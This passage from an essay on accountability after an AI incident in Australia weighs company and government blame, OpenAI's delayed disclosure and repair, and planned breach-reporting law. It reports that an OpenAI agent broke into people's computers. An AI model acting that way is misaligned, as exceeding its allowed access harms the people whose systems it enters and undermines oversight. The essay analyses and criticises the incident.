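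A defender of the race could reply that the harm was small, as Albanese said, and that some accidents are unavoidable if democracies are to stay ahead. This is a fair argument for continuing to develop AI after such an accident. It may even persuade Australians, who have reason to prefer American AI to Chinese AI. But the developer still has duties of disclosure and repair. OpenAI partly met the duty of repair by apologizing, setting up an Australian task force and offering credits from a $1 billion fund to pay for government work.

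### Governments that refuse to regulate

Proponents can argue that it is unfair to focus on the companies. Several AI chiefs have asked governments to supervise them, and Amodei has publicly put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at one in four. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has nevertheless encouraged "self-policing" and that the September accord is voluntary. A government that has heard such warnings cannot plead ignorance. If it declines to act, it shares the blame for what follows, and the legislators who support it share the blame to a lesser degree.

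The reply is right about governments, though companies that spent years lobbying against binding rules have less right to make it. It also does little to excuse the developer, which needs no law to do what it says the law should require. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that reporting was currently up to them, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. If so, OpenAI chose to wait. Kwon told the committee that the company had been trying to find a standard for its "voluntary actions". The industry had no such standard, but a company does not need one to know that it should tell people when it has broken into their computers.

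In November, Albanese's government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review of the incident. It plans to introduce legislation in 2027 to create an AI safety regulator and require companies to report such incidents. It is also considering a new offense, suggested by the review, for a company whose model engages in harmful conduct that the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent. The offense would partly address the problem of many hands, because prosecutors would not have to show that anyone at the company intended the harm. A developer could still argue that competition with China had made its shortcuts reasonable, but an Australian court would decide whether they were.
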